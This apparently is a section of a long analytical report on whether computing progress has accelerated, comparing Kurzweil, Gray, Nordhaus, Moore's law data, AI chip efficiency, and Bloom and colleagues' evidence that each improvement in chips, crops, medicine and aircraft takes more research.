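Both series show doubling times shrinking, and their latest rates match. But from 1910 to 1950, Kurzweil's doubling time implies a 10,000-fold improvement, while Gray's implies about 50-fold. The size of the estimated acceleration therefore depends on the oldest machines, which are also the hardest to measure.

Part of the last step in Gray's figures may come from a change in what he counted. He attributes the one-year doubling to improvements of 60% a year in hardware and 40% a year in software. If the earlier periods cover only hardware, the fair comparison is between the earlier rate of 35% a year and hardware's later rate of 60%, which is a doubling every 18 months. Growth would still have accelerated, but by much less than Gray's figures suggest.

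Kurzweil has two explanations for the bend. Computing passed through five technologies, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and he thinks each new one sped up progress when the old one slowed down. He also thinks that people put more resources into improving computers as computers become more useful for the money. Under the second explanation, the added resources could produce the bend even if researchers were not getting more productive.

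### Two jumps in Nordhaus's data

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus, is the most careful reconstruction of the early record. It compares machines with a person calculating by hand. The cost of a computation includes interest, depreciation and, where known, the cost of running the machine. That cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

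Nordhaus also calculates growth from the median machine of one era to that of the next. The following table converts his logarithmic rates to ordinary yearly percentages.

| From | To | Growth in computing per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation by hand | Late 19th century | 4% |
| Late 19th century | 1900–1939 | 1% |
| 1900–1939 | 1940s | 5% |
| 1940s | 1950s | 48% |
| 1950s | 1960s | 53% |
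| 1960s | 1970s | 36% |
| 1970s | 1980s | 33% |
| 1980s | 1990s | 110% |
| 1990s | 2000–2006 | 83% |

Nordhaus's statistical test dates the first acceleration in this record to about 1944, when electronic computers began to replace machines with moving parts, and he finds a second from 1985. In between, growth slowed for two decades. A process that steadily feeds on itself should not slow down like this without some outside interruption.

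Kurzweil's first period, 1910 to 1950, includes the first jump. Averaging three slow decades with a few extremely fast years gives a moderate doubling time that probably describes very little of the period, and it makes his series seem to speed up in gentle steps. With the boundary at 1944, the same history looks more like a sudden change followed by forty years of roughly steady growth.

The pre-war data are poor. Nordhaus collected figures for 32 early technologies and considered only 12 reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. It also isn't obvious which technology was best. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a champion abacus user beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four rounds out of five. But a threefold error spread over 40 years changes the growth rate by less than three percentage points, so bad data can't explain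 the change around 1944. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) had found a similar contrast, with perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the war and growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001.

### A statistical test on record-setting machines

Formal tests are more reliable than looking at a chart for judging whether improvement has sped up. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested six series in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. Three measure performance: storage per unit of volume, data transmission speed and calculations per second. The other three measure the same things per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century.

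They fitted a curve that includes steady exponential growth as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here α and β set the starting level and speed, and λ sets the bend. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69 × |λ| years every year. With λ at −0.1, a doubling time of seven years would shrink by about 25 days a year and reach zero after about a century, when the curve goes to infinity. The test also allowed for similarity between errors close together in time, which a simple straight-line fit ignores.

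λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series. This is the strongest evidence that information technology improved at a rising rate over the long run.

The kind of acceleration is harder to determine. Nagy and colleagues also fitted two other curves, one made of two exponentials with a single change of slope and the other a double exponential, which Kurzweil had proposed. They scored each curve on its fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-piece curve beat the curve with λ in five of the six series, and the double exponential lost to it in four. But the differences were too small to show which curve was best.

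A two-piece exponential speeds up once and then grows at a constant rate, while the curve with λ keeps speeding up until it reaches infinity at a finite date. Both fit past data about equally well, and the estimates of that date are too uncertain to mean much. Nordhaus's results better support a small number of jumps, although Nagy and colleagues warn against reading their own fitted breakpoints as technological revolutions.

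They used only machines that set a record, because a database with many gaps can still show the best available technology reasonably well. This choice can create some upward bend by itself. If a database has three machines from one decade and 300 from a later one, the best of the 300 will probably be further above its decade's average than the best of the three, even if average machines improved at a constant rate. Raw speed records have another problem, since a government can set one by paying for a bigger supercomputer. The three per-dollar series avoid this second problem and also bend upward.

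### The pace of Moore's law

Moore's law started with a slowdown. In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. In 1975, he changed this to every two years, which lowered the predicted yearly growth from 100% to 41%.

The technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi writes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore divided the growth since 1959 into three parts. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and smaller components had raised density about 32-fold. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but Moore's trend required a 64,000-fold increase, so he credited the remaining factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". He thought engineers had nearly exhausted that source. Tuomi adds that the memory chip Moore used as his latest example held only 16,384 bits, so growth may have fallen short of yearly doubling even in the first decade.

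In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2018), Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas, traces the popular 18-month doubling time to a different source, memory chips, which quadrupled in capacity every three years from the mid-1970s. He focuses more on cost. A transistor's cost equals the cost of processing a unit area of silicon multiplied by the area the transistor needs. Each new generation of factory technology was supposed to halve that area, while the cost per unit area stayed roughly constant over long periods. The time between generations then determines how fast transistors get cheaper.

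| Period | Time between generations | Fall in cost per transistor, per year | Growth in transistors per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s to mid-1990s | 3 years | 21% | 26% |
| Mid-1990s to 2014 | 2 years | 29% | 41% |
| After 2014, at Intel | almost 4 years | 16% | 19% |

The change in the 1990s was a true acceleration with a known cause. To make American chipmakers more competitive, SEMATECH set up a shared roadmap so that the many necessary technologies would be ready at the same time. Intel also had to hurry because its factories had fallen behind those of memory makers. This episode supports the view in Mollick (2006) that Moore's law is an important example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. It gives less support to the expectation that acceleration will continue by itself, because the industry shortened the interval between chip generations by coordinating better, and the gain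 in speed ended after about two decades.

The rates in the table assume that each generation halved the area per transistor, but the actual reductions were smaller. At Intel, the area shrank by an average of only 38% per generation over much of the fast period, because connections between transistors took up more room. With two years per generation, that is 21% a year, about the same as halving every three years. Processing costs also rose because the industry never adopted the larger silicon wafers it had expected to lower them. Flamm finds that the prices of memory chips, custom chips made in contract factories and Intel processors have recently fallen more slowly, although some evidence on Intel's prices conflicts with this.

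### How to price a better computer

Prices can measure the benefits of progress better than transistor counts, but a new computer is not the same product as an old one. A hedonic price index adjusts for the differences by estimating what buyers pay for each feature.

Suppose a computer with a 60-megahertz processor costs $1,500 this year, and an otherwise identical one with a 100-megahertz processor costs $2,000. Next year, the faster one costs $1,500. A customer who spends $1,500 each year sees no change in price, but a hedonic index falls by 25%, because the price of a computer of the same quality has dropped from $2,000 to $1,500.

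To build a hedonic index, economists regress price on speed, memory and other features, plus a separate term for each year. The yearly term captures how much the price changed for a given set of features. The method works well when the features describe what people want. Flamm found that a few characteristics of a processor explain 99% of the variation in its benchmark performance, so he argues that any hedonic index for processors should include them. The method is harder to apply to laptops because, as Tuomi points out, adding memory used to shorten battery life, which makes the value of more memory to a laptop owner unclear.

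Tuomi reports two estimates of how fast personal computer prices fell in the late 1990s. In one, quality-adjusted prices fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. The time for prices to halve shrank from 42 months to 20 and then to 16. In the other, by the economist Ariel Pakes, prices fell by only about 17% a year from 1995 to 2000. Someone who added Pakes's figure to the end of the older record would conclude that price declines never sped up. The two estimates cover nearly the same product and years, so the choice of method alone can determine whether an estimate shows an acceleration.

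Nordhaus used direct measures of computing performance instead of hedonic indexes because he thought the list of important features changes too much over time.

### Tuomi's critique and Kurzweil's answer

Tuomi claims more broadly that Moore's law was never valid and therefore never ended. He argues that people kept changing its meaning and chose data to suit each version. In his account, the law first referred to the number of components on the cheapest chip, then to the number on the most complex chip, then to processor speed, and then to computing power per dollar.

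In his test on Intel's processors, progress was irregular. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade. After the 386 arrived, the doubling time was closer to 33 months, and within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families it was 54 months. By this evidence, Moore's law was slowing down while Gray and Kurzweil saw computing speed up.

But that result depends heavily on where the series ends. By July 2001, Intel's Pentium 4 had about 42 million transistors, compared with 2,250 on the first microprocessor in Tuomi's data. The count therefore doubled roughly every two years over the whole period, as Moore predicted in 1975. "Never valid" is too strong for the two-year version of Moore's law, though Tuomi is right about the 18-month version, which would have required about 1.5 billion transistors by 2000.

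Much of the late catch-up came from adding memory. In June 1998, Intel released a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. A few months later, it released a version with the same clock speed and 19 million transistors. The count rose 2.5-fold because it now included memory that Intel had moved onto the chip.

People can also choose how to date the chips. A 16-kilobit memory chip dates from 1976 if we use the year it became available, or from about 1983 if we use the year its sales peaked. Using launch dates for early chips and sales peaks for later ones would make progress look slower, and the opposite choice would make it look faster.

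Kurzweil had already answered part of this critique in his 2001 essay. He argued that transistor size and number are too narrow as measures, and that the right one is speed per dollar, which also includes improvements in how engineers organize a processor. Irregular growth in transistor counts doesn't refute a trend in speed per dollar. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and something else to take over.

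This answers the objection about transistor counts well, but it doesn't settle the dispute about prices. Tuomi collected the price studies available around 1990, which mostly found quality-adjusted declines of 20 to 30% a year. At those rates, prices halve every 23 to 37 months. (Tuomi's conversion gives 32 to 45 months, which is too slow.) Both ranges are longer than the commonly quoted 18 months, and much longer than the 12 months that Gray and Kurzweil reported for the same period.

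Kurzweil's explanation for yearly doubling also fits the 1980s badly. He reasoned that transistor counts and circuit speeds both double every two years, so computing power quadruples in that time. In Tuomi's data, the clock speeds of desktop computers rose only about fourfold in the first decade, or 15% a year, and somewhat less than tenfold from 1986 to 1995. The rapid increase that Kurzweil's reasoning requires began around 1994.

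### What happened after 2000

The late 1990s were an exceptional time. For decades, smaller transistors had used less power, so engineers could put twice as many in the same area without making the chip hotter. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004. From then on, more transistors meant more heat, and clock speeds stalled, so chipmakers put several processor cores on each chip instead.

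Whether progress slowed at that point depends on the task. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 with industry benchmarks, mostly for servers. The speed at which a processor finishes a single task improved more slowly from around 2005. The number of tasks it can complete in a given time, which rises with extra cores, kept improving at about the old rate until around 2015.

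Coyle and Hampton also calculated the cost of computing for ordinary processors (CPUs) and for graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip that most AI developers use. GPUs enter the data in 2006. To combine the two, they had to guess how quickly users switched to GPUs. In one version the GPU share reaches 5% by 2022, and in another 50%. The table below converts their results into growth in computing per dollar.

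| Period | CPUs | GPUs | Combined, 5% GPUs by 2022 | Combined, 50% GPUs by 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% a year | – | 57% a year | 57% a year |
| 2005–2015 | 23% a year | 39% a year | 23% a year | 23% a year |
| 2015–2022 | 3% a year | 21% a year | 4% a year | 21% a year |

Progress almost stops after 2015 if GPUs have a small share, but hardly slows if they have a large one. Whether the second slowdown appears therefore depends on the choice of weights. The first slowdown appears in both versions, with growth falling from 57% to 23%. In a third version, weighted by the shares of CPUs and GPUs in the world's top supercomputers, growth falls from 55% to 26%. Coyle and Hampton say in their abstract that the slowdown began in the mid-2010s and not earlier, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

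The 3% figure for CPUs is probably too low. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them computing became more expensive after 2015. Growth on the other three was between 6% and 12% a year. Shortages during the pandemic also raised prices at the end of the period, although the slowdown started before the pandemic. Another index that Coyle and Hampton cite, based on transistors sold, has a smaller boom in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown afterwards. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain, but there is no sign of a new acceleration in these results.

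The end date matters more than any other choice in this debate. Gray wrote in 1999 and Kurzweil in 2001, during or just after the fastest growth in Nordhaus's record. Nagy and colleagues published in 2011 but used a database from 2006, too early to include most of the slowdown. Each had good reason to think the growth rate was rising, but when the record is extended to 2022, the rate falls over the last two decades.

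Kurzweil's projections have had the same trouble. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay on Substack, he expected $1,000 to buy about 10 million billion operations a second by 2023, but his own data fell short by a factor of about 100, or six to seven doublings. He was right that a different kind of chip would keep progress going when ordinary processors slowed. But GPUs have so far not "picked up the pace" as his theory requires, since they improved much more slowly per year after 2015 than CPUs did before 2005.

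### AI chips and larger budgets

Coyle and Hampton's data end just before companies began buying AI chips on a very large scale. Headline performance has risen quickly since then, partly because the chips have become bigger and use more electricity. Nvidia rates its 2020 A100 chip at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second with a power limit of 400 watts, and its 2024 B200 at about 2,250 trillion with a limit of 1,000 watts.

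Performance per chip thus rose about sevenfold in four years, but performance per watt rose less than threefold, or about 30% a year. The B200 also joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, so it isn't really comparable to an A100 as a single chip. The H100, released between them in 2022, does about 990 trillion operations a second with 700 watts. Performance per watt rose 1.8-fold from the A100 to the H100 and 1.6-fold from the H100 to the B200. These two steps don't show acceleration, though they are too few to establish a slowdown.

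More recent progress seems similar. The second version of OpenAI's Jalapeño has 25% more performance per watt than the first, which is a little less than Nvidia's chips gain in a year.

Performance per dollar is harder to track because large buyers negotiate their own prices, and a shortage can raise a chip's price even when its technology has improved. The 21% a year that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs up to 2022 is still a useful reference point, but it may not hold for chips sold since.

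AI chips can also gain speed by using shorter numbers. A chip that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may do twice as many operations a second with similar circuits. Gray's measure would show no improvement, because each operation handles half as many bits. An AI developer still benefits if the model works as well with the shorter numbers. But developers can't keep halving the length of the numbers, so the switch to shorter ones can produce a burst of growth without a lasting rise in the growth rate. Coyle and Hampton avoided this problem by measuring every GPU at the same 32-bit precision.

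Growth in the total computing power available to AI companies can accelerate even if chip improvement doesn't. If a company's computing power quadruples in a year while performance per dollar rises by 21%, its spending on computing must have risen about 3.3-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for only about a seventh of the growth in computing power, and larger budgets account for the rest.

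Coyle and Hampton cite research from 2022 that found the computing used to develop the largest AI models was rising at an accelerating pace. This is poor evidence that computing technology is improving faster, because a company that buys ten times as many identical chips gets ten times the computing power without any technical progress. The total computing used may still matter more than the performance of one chip for forecasting what AI models will be able to do.

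## How much more research does each improvement take?

From 1971 to 2014, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about 14% more research than the one before, so research effort rose 18-fold over the period. Critics have good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but every count of actual spending so far shows a large increase.

The figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), probably the best-known study of what it costs to keep a technology improving. The four economists begin with an identity:

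growth rate of a technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, both of which come from data. Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant. If it is, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate forever, and doubling the number of researchers can double that rate.

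Transistor counts still doubled about every two years in 2014, although 18 times as many researchers were working on chips. If research productivity had stayed constant, growth would have been 18 times as fast, and the counts would have doubled about every 40 days. Research productivity in chip design must therefore have fallen 18-fold.

Bloom and colleagues give the growth rate of Moore's law as 35% a year. This rate is continuously compounded (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by two years) and is equivalent to an ordinary annual increase of 41%. Their figure of 6.8% a year for the fall in research productivity is also a continuous rate. In ordinary percentages, research effort rose by about 7% a year and research productivity fell by about 6.5% a year, halving about every ten years.

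"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the 35% growth rate as constant for the whole period instead of measuring growth year by year. This is a simplification, since the pace of new chip generations changed in the 1990s, but it matters little because research effort rose 18-fold. Even if growth had been twice as fast in 2014 as in 1971, research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of nine.

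### Turning research budgets into researchers

Companies publish their research spending more often than the number of people doing the research, and much of the money goes to equipment. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide research spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of researchers a company could hire at that wage if it spent its whole research budget on salaries.

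Clancy's OECD review *Are ideas getting harder to find?* gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Its spending has quadrupled, but so has the salary, so it has 1,000 effective researchers in both years.

For chips, the study adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment worldwide. It includes once-important companies such as Fairchild, because leaving them out would make the early effort look too small. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the total in 1971. If the data still miss more research in 1971 than in 2014, the estimated 18-fold rise is too high.

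Another difficulty is that companies such as IBM and Samsung also do research unrelated to chips. Bloom and colleagues use the share of a company's patents that concern semiconductors to estimate how much of its research to count. In their narrow version, they apply this adjustment to every company, including Intel, whose share of semiconductor patents fell from 75% in 1970 to 8% in 2010.

| Spending counted | Rise in research effort, 1971–2014 | Extra research for each doubling |
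|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 14% |
| Narrow: every company weighted by its patents | 8-fold | 10% |
| Narrow, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 11-fold | 12% |
| Broad, with less weight on the same firms | 26-fold | 16% |
| Intel only, narrow | 347-fold | 31% |

The last column assumes a steady doubling every two years. The figure for Intel alone mostly reflects Intel's growth from a tiny company to a huge one, so it is a poor guide to how hard the research became.

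The choice of wage may also make the rise look too small. Nintil, a blog that reran the calculation, questions the use of American wages for companies in Taiwan and Europe. If engineers in Taiwan earn less than American graduates, the study undercounts them, and the undercount would have grown as companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, became much more important.

### Crops, medicine and companies

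Bloom and colleagues applied the same method to several other fields. For crops, output is the percentage growth in yield per acre. For cancer and heart disease, output is years of life saved, and clinical trials or scientific papers serve as a proxy for research spending. For companies, the table uses growth in sales.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
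| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| 469 US companies | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold |

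The crop figures cover only research on better seeds. When Bloom and colleagues add research on crop protection, such as pesticides, the fall in research productivity for corn shrinks to 12-fold, and cotton research becomes more productive over time. The cancer result depends just as heavily on the measure of effort. When they count papers instead of clinical trials, research productivity falls by a factor of only 1.2.

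The company data cover far more of the economy, but sales are a crude measure of innovation. A company can sell more because it enters a new market, and its growth may slow as it ages, whatever its researchers do. Bloom and colleagues also leave out decades in which a company's sales shrank, although the result holds when they relax this rule. About 12% of the 469 companies had rising research productivity.

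Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold while the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times. Corn research lost far more of its productivity while yields less than doubled. Bloom and colleagues conclude that chips have the weakest diminishing returns of any case they measured this way. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research quickly and achieved so many doublings. The weaker diminishing returns also matter for whether better computers could drive their own improvement.

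### What counts as one idea

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, is the most thorough critique. It argues that the answer depends on what counts as an idea. Suppose an engineer finds a way to make every transistor 10% smaller. About 11% more transistors then fit on any chip, whether it holds a thousand or a billion. If each idea raises the count by a fixed percentage in this way, steady percentage growth means that ideas arrive at a steady rate, and 18 times as many researchers are producing the same number of ideas as before.

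But if we assume each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the yearly increase in transistors per chip grew about 1.2 million-fold over that period, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold. This calculation uses the same transistor counts and spending as the previous one.

Bloom and colleagues replied in September 2021 that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth as their measure because steady percentage growth in technology underlies the long rise in living standards. They had already conceded in their paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title.

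This reply seems right, but it narrows the claim. The study shows that constant percentage growth in transistor counts took more and more research, and percentage growth is the relevant measure in a debate about acceleration. The study can't show that engineers are running out of insights, because it doesn't count them.

*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, illustrates the objection with cooks who invent one recipe a year. Their collection grows by 10% when they have ten recipes and by 1% when they have 100, yet inventing a recipe has not become harder. According to the article, growth models already allow for this. In those models, a fixed amount of real resources produces a fixed number of innovations, but researchers' resources improve as the economy grows, so the same number of effective researchers can keep percentage growth constant.

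That answer works better for the whole economy than for chips. Suppose real resources produced transistors at a fixed rate. A constant number of researchers could then sustain 41% growth only if the resources behind each researcher also grew by 41% a year. Computers improved about that fast for a time, but salaries, buildings and most laboratory equipment did not. A constant number of researchers was therefore never very likely to keep Moore's law going, and the amount of extra effort it took is the more informative result.

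Guzey and colleagues also point out that the study measures progress in different units for different fields. Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved, rather than percentage growth, because life expectancy has risen by a roughly constant number of years per decade. They use percentages for crop yields, even though yields have also risen by roughly constant amounts. In their reply, Bloom and colleagues argue that linear growth strengthens their case, because if adding the same amount each year takes ever more research, constant percentage growth must be harder still. This defends their general conclusion, but it doesn't make the falls in research productivity for medicine and crops comparable in size.

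### Sensors, radios and power supplies

Chip companies do a lot of research that isn't meant to fit more transistors on a chip. Guzey and colleagues print a letter from someone who worked for two of the companies in the data. The writer lists temperature sensors, camera chips, radio chips and power supplies, many of which use manufacturing processes with low transistor density. Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia together account for 102,000 effective researchers in 2014 in the study's broad data, although all three design chips and leave the manufacturing to other companies.

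This is a serious problem for the main estimate. The narrow version addresses part of it and still gives an 8-fold rise. To test the rest, What's New Under the Sun calculates that research productivity could have stayed constant only if the share of chip research aimed at transistor counts fell from 100% in 1970 to about 5% in 2015. The share has surely fallen, but a drop that large is hard to believe.

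For a cleaner test, Nintil counted only TSMC and the companies that supply manufacturing equipment, leaving out the firms that design chips. Between 1995 and 2015, research spending at the counted companies rose about 15-fold. Their effective researchers rose about 8-fold, or 11% a year, which is faster than the 7% in the main estimate. Nintil takes this as agreement with the narrow estimate, which was also an 8-fold rise, but over 43 years. The 11% may be too high for the industry as a whole, because some of the increase probably reflects work moving to TSMC from companies that used to run their own factories.

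### Talent and ageing companies

Dividing research spending by wages is supposed to adjust for talent. If a company runs out of excellent researchers and hires weaker ones, it should pay them less, so they count for less in the total. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay differs nearly enough for this to work. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first computers, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, about 1.2 times the average for a male graduate.

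Guzey and colleagues imagine that ten geniuses produce all the ideas behind Moore's law until Google hires them away. The chip industry replaces them with 1,000 ordinary researchers, each paid a fifth as much. Its wage bill rises 20-fold, so the study would record a 20-fold rise in research effort even though the problem is no harder than before. Software companies do compete for engineers who might once have designed chips, but Guzey and colleagues have no solid data on how the talent of chip researchers changed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

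They also show how four assumptions could erase the whole increase:

| Assumption | Rise in research effort that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 18-fold |
| Count only semiconductor research, using the study's patent weights | 8-fold |
| Half of that research now concerns other uses of semiconductors | 4-fold |
| Researchers' typical ability fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile | None |
| Older, more bureaucratic companies make research twice as hard | Effort falls by half |

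Only the first adjustment rests on the spending and patent data. Guzey and colleagues present the exercise as hypothetical and find it implausible that the required number of researchers stayed constant. The last adjustment also changes the question. If bureaucracy makes researchers half as productive, research productivity really has fallen, but the cause is how companies work, not the technology.

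Clancy treats changes in institutions as a plausible alternative to the view that nature makes each further improvement harder. Nintil notes that Intel raised its research spending 6.7-fold from 1996 to 2015 and AMD only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors later improved much more. But AMD could rely on TSMC's factories and may have learned from Intel, so the spending data can't separate the two explanations.

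Researchers may also duplicate each other's work. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues assume in one test that doubling the number of researchers raises useful effort by only 68%. Research productivity in chips then halves every 14 years instead of every ten.

### Transistor counts or computing speed

In Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*, the physicist Richard Jones objects to measuring output by transistor count, because users want computing power, however many transistors it takes. Growth in processor performance slowed in the mid-2000s, and when Jones uses that measure, the research cost of each doubling rises by about 18% a year after inflation.

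His correction makes the fall in research productivity steeper, though 18% is probably too pessimistic for computing as a whole, because graphics chips kept improving faster than ordinary processors. Henry Kressel, whose objection Clancy reports, agrees that doubling transistor counts has become harder, but argues that much research now goes into other goals, such as energy efficiency, and that overall progress remains robust. A complete measure would have to include those gains and also the effort behind them, which the narrow estimates leave out.

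### Why harder research did not mean slower progress

The study measured percentage growth in transistor counts, not economic value. An extra 1% on a chip with billions of transistors may be worth far more than an extra 1% on a chip with 2,300. Some readers still took the study as proof that innovation is drying up. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) claimed that each researcher's output is now 18 times less effective at generating economic value.

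Bloom and colleagues assumed steady growth under Moore's law up to 2014 and estimated how much research that growth took, so their study does not show that Moore's law had slowed. They think companies kept paying for the research because so many industries wanted better chips. Flamm and others describe a later slowdown, which is separate evidence and would make the fall in research productivity larger.

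The study's figures suggest that if the number of researchers stopped growing, chips would keep improving, but at a falling percentage rate. If each doubling takes 14% more work than the last, the next would take 2.3 years instead of two, and the fifth would take almost four.

The same arithmetic allows for acceleration. Suppose effort grew by 15% a year instead of 7%, and each doubling still made research harder by the same proportion. Doubling times would shrink for a while and then settle at about one year. Research productivity would fall faster than before because the doublings would come more quickly.

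## Do other technologies show the same pattern as chips?

Most technologies with a long record improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, as chips do, but the percentage is usually much lower. Chips stand out more for how well their designers have coped with complexity. New fighter aircraft and new drugs have become far more expensive, while chips have gained billions of transistors without taking decades to design. However, not every other technology takes longer and longer to develop.

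### DARPA's chart of aircraft, cars and chips

Around 2010, the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called META, which aimed to make military vehicles as quick to design as chips. Eremenko and Wiedenman made the case for it in *Adaptive Vehicle Make (AVM)* (2011) with a chart of development time against complexity. Development time covers design, integration and testing, on a scale from 0 to 240 months. Complexity is the number of parts plus lines of software code, on a logarithmic scale from a thousand to ten billion.

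On this chart, aerospace vehicles take much longer to develop as they become more complex. Chips became several powers of ten more complex between Intel's 8088 and its Xeon processors, with little change in development time. The chart also marks new design methods in the chip and car industries. META was supposed to bring a similar change in design methods to military vehicles and cut development effort about fivefold.

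The same slide compares growth in cost:

| Industry | Growth in cost per year | Cost after 50 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace, since 1960 | 8–12% | 47 to 290 times as high |
| Cars, since 1960 | 4% | 7 times as high |
| Chips, since 1970 | about 0% | unchanged |

These rates include inflation. US consumer prices rose by about 4% a year over the period, so the real cost of cars hardly changed.

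The slide gives no values or source for its points, and it labels only two aerospace vehicles, one from the 1960s and one from the 1990s. It also doesn't define "cost". Zero growth is believable if "cost" means the price of a finished chip, but if it means the cost of designing one, the figure conflicts with nearly everything else known about chip design, including the growth of Intel's design teams.

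DARPA later described chips much less favourably. I-Connect007's *Affordable Designer Circuits that Do More with Less Power* (2015) reports DARPA's view that a custom chip could cost up to $100 million and take more than two years. In IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Plans a Major Remake of U.S. Electronics*, DARPA's Bill Chappell says that most aspects of electronics are getting more expensive and need larger design teams. Both descriptions deserve some suspicion, because DARPA wanted chips as a model for vehicles in 2011 and later wanted to fund chip research.

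The complexity scale has a more basic problem, because it gives a turbine blade, a transistor and a line of code the same weight. A chip moves far to the right when its designers add memory, which takes little work. An aircraft moves to the right mainly because of software. According to *Exponential Growth of System Complexity*, from the aerospace industry group SAVI, the amount of code in aircraft has doubled about every four years for at least five decades. That is roughly a 6,000-fold increase, and the number of physical parts has certainly not grown that much. The chart also ignores team size, so an industry could keep its line flat by hiring more designers.

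Tate, an operations researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), looks at broader data on US weapons programmes and finds that the trend toward longer development is confined to a handful of high-profile programmes. He agrees with DARPA that complexity drives development time. But IDA reports that computer-aided design, simulation and physics-based models have improved hardware design enough to offset an enormous rise in complexity. Many weapons programmes therefore seem to have done what chip projects did, using better tools to build more complicated things in about the same time.

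### Fighter aircraft and new drugs

Data on the cost of fighter aircraft cover a much longer period. In 1979 Norman Augustine, a US defence official, found that the unit cost of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. This trend, which became known as Augustine's law, amounts to growth of 12% a year, or about 9% after inflation.

*Updating Augustine's Law* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that fighter prices have kept rising rapidly. The F-35 cost an average of $140 million when it entered service in 2016, and the Air Force's estimate for a new crewed fighter was $300 million. The Pentagon planned to buy 86 fighters in 2025, 72% fewer than in 1985.

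These prices exclude research and development, so they are only indirect evidence about design. They may also have risen for reasons that have little to do with engineering. CSIS points to mergers among defence companies, contracts that reimburse whatever a project costs, and the way the Pentagon sets requirements. Eremenko (2019), in *The past, present, and future of the model-based digital design thread*, replies that Augustine found a similar exponential trend for commercial airliners, which airlines buy outside the Pentagon's procurement system.

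But management matters a lot. SpaceX spent about $400 million developing its Falcon 9 rocket, including the smaller Falcon 1 that preceded it. When NASA later entered the Falcon 9's specifications into its standard cost model, the model predicted almost $4 billion under NASA's usual methods and $1.7 billion under a more commercial approach. The rocket was equally complex in all three cases, so complexity alone can't explain why aerospace projects cost so much.

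Drug research has also become less productive, a trend known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards). In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of roughly 80-fold. Bloom and colleagues, who adjust spending for wages, estimate a slower decline. They find a fivefold fall from 1970 to 2014, equivalent to halving about every 19 years.

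A count of new drugs is as crude as a count of transistors, since a cure for a deadly disease and a slight improvement on an old pill each count as one. Scannell and colleagues also point out that old drugs keep working. A new drug has to improve on a growing stock of cheap treatments, so falling output per dollar doesn't necessarily mean researchers have become worse at finding molecules.

### Why a jet engine is harder to design than a chip

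de Weck (2016), in *When is complex too complex?*, reports an experiment on how effort grows with complexity. Seventeen volunteers built twelve model molecules from a ball-and-stick kit. De Weck rated each molecule's complexity by its parts, its connections and how tangled the pattern of connections was. Building time rose with about the 1.5th power of complexity.

He then compared two generations of aircraft engine and rated the newer one 42% more complex. If engines follow the same rule as the toy molecules, the newer engine would cost 69% more to develop. The experiment is slim evidence about jet engines, but it suggests how fast design effort could have grown for chips if designers hadn't avoided this pattern. Under the rule, a design a million times as complex takes a billion times the effort.

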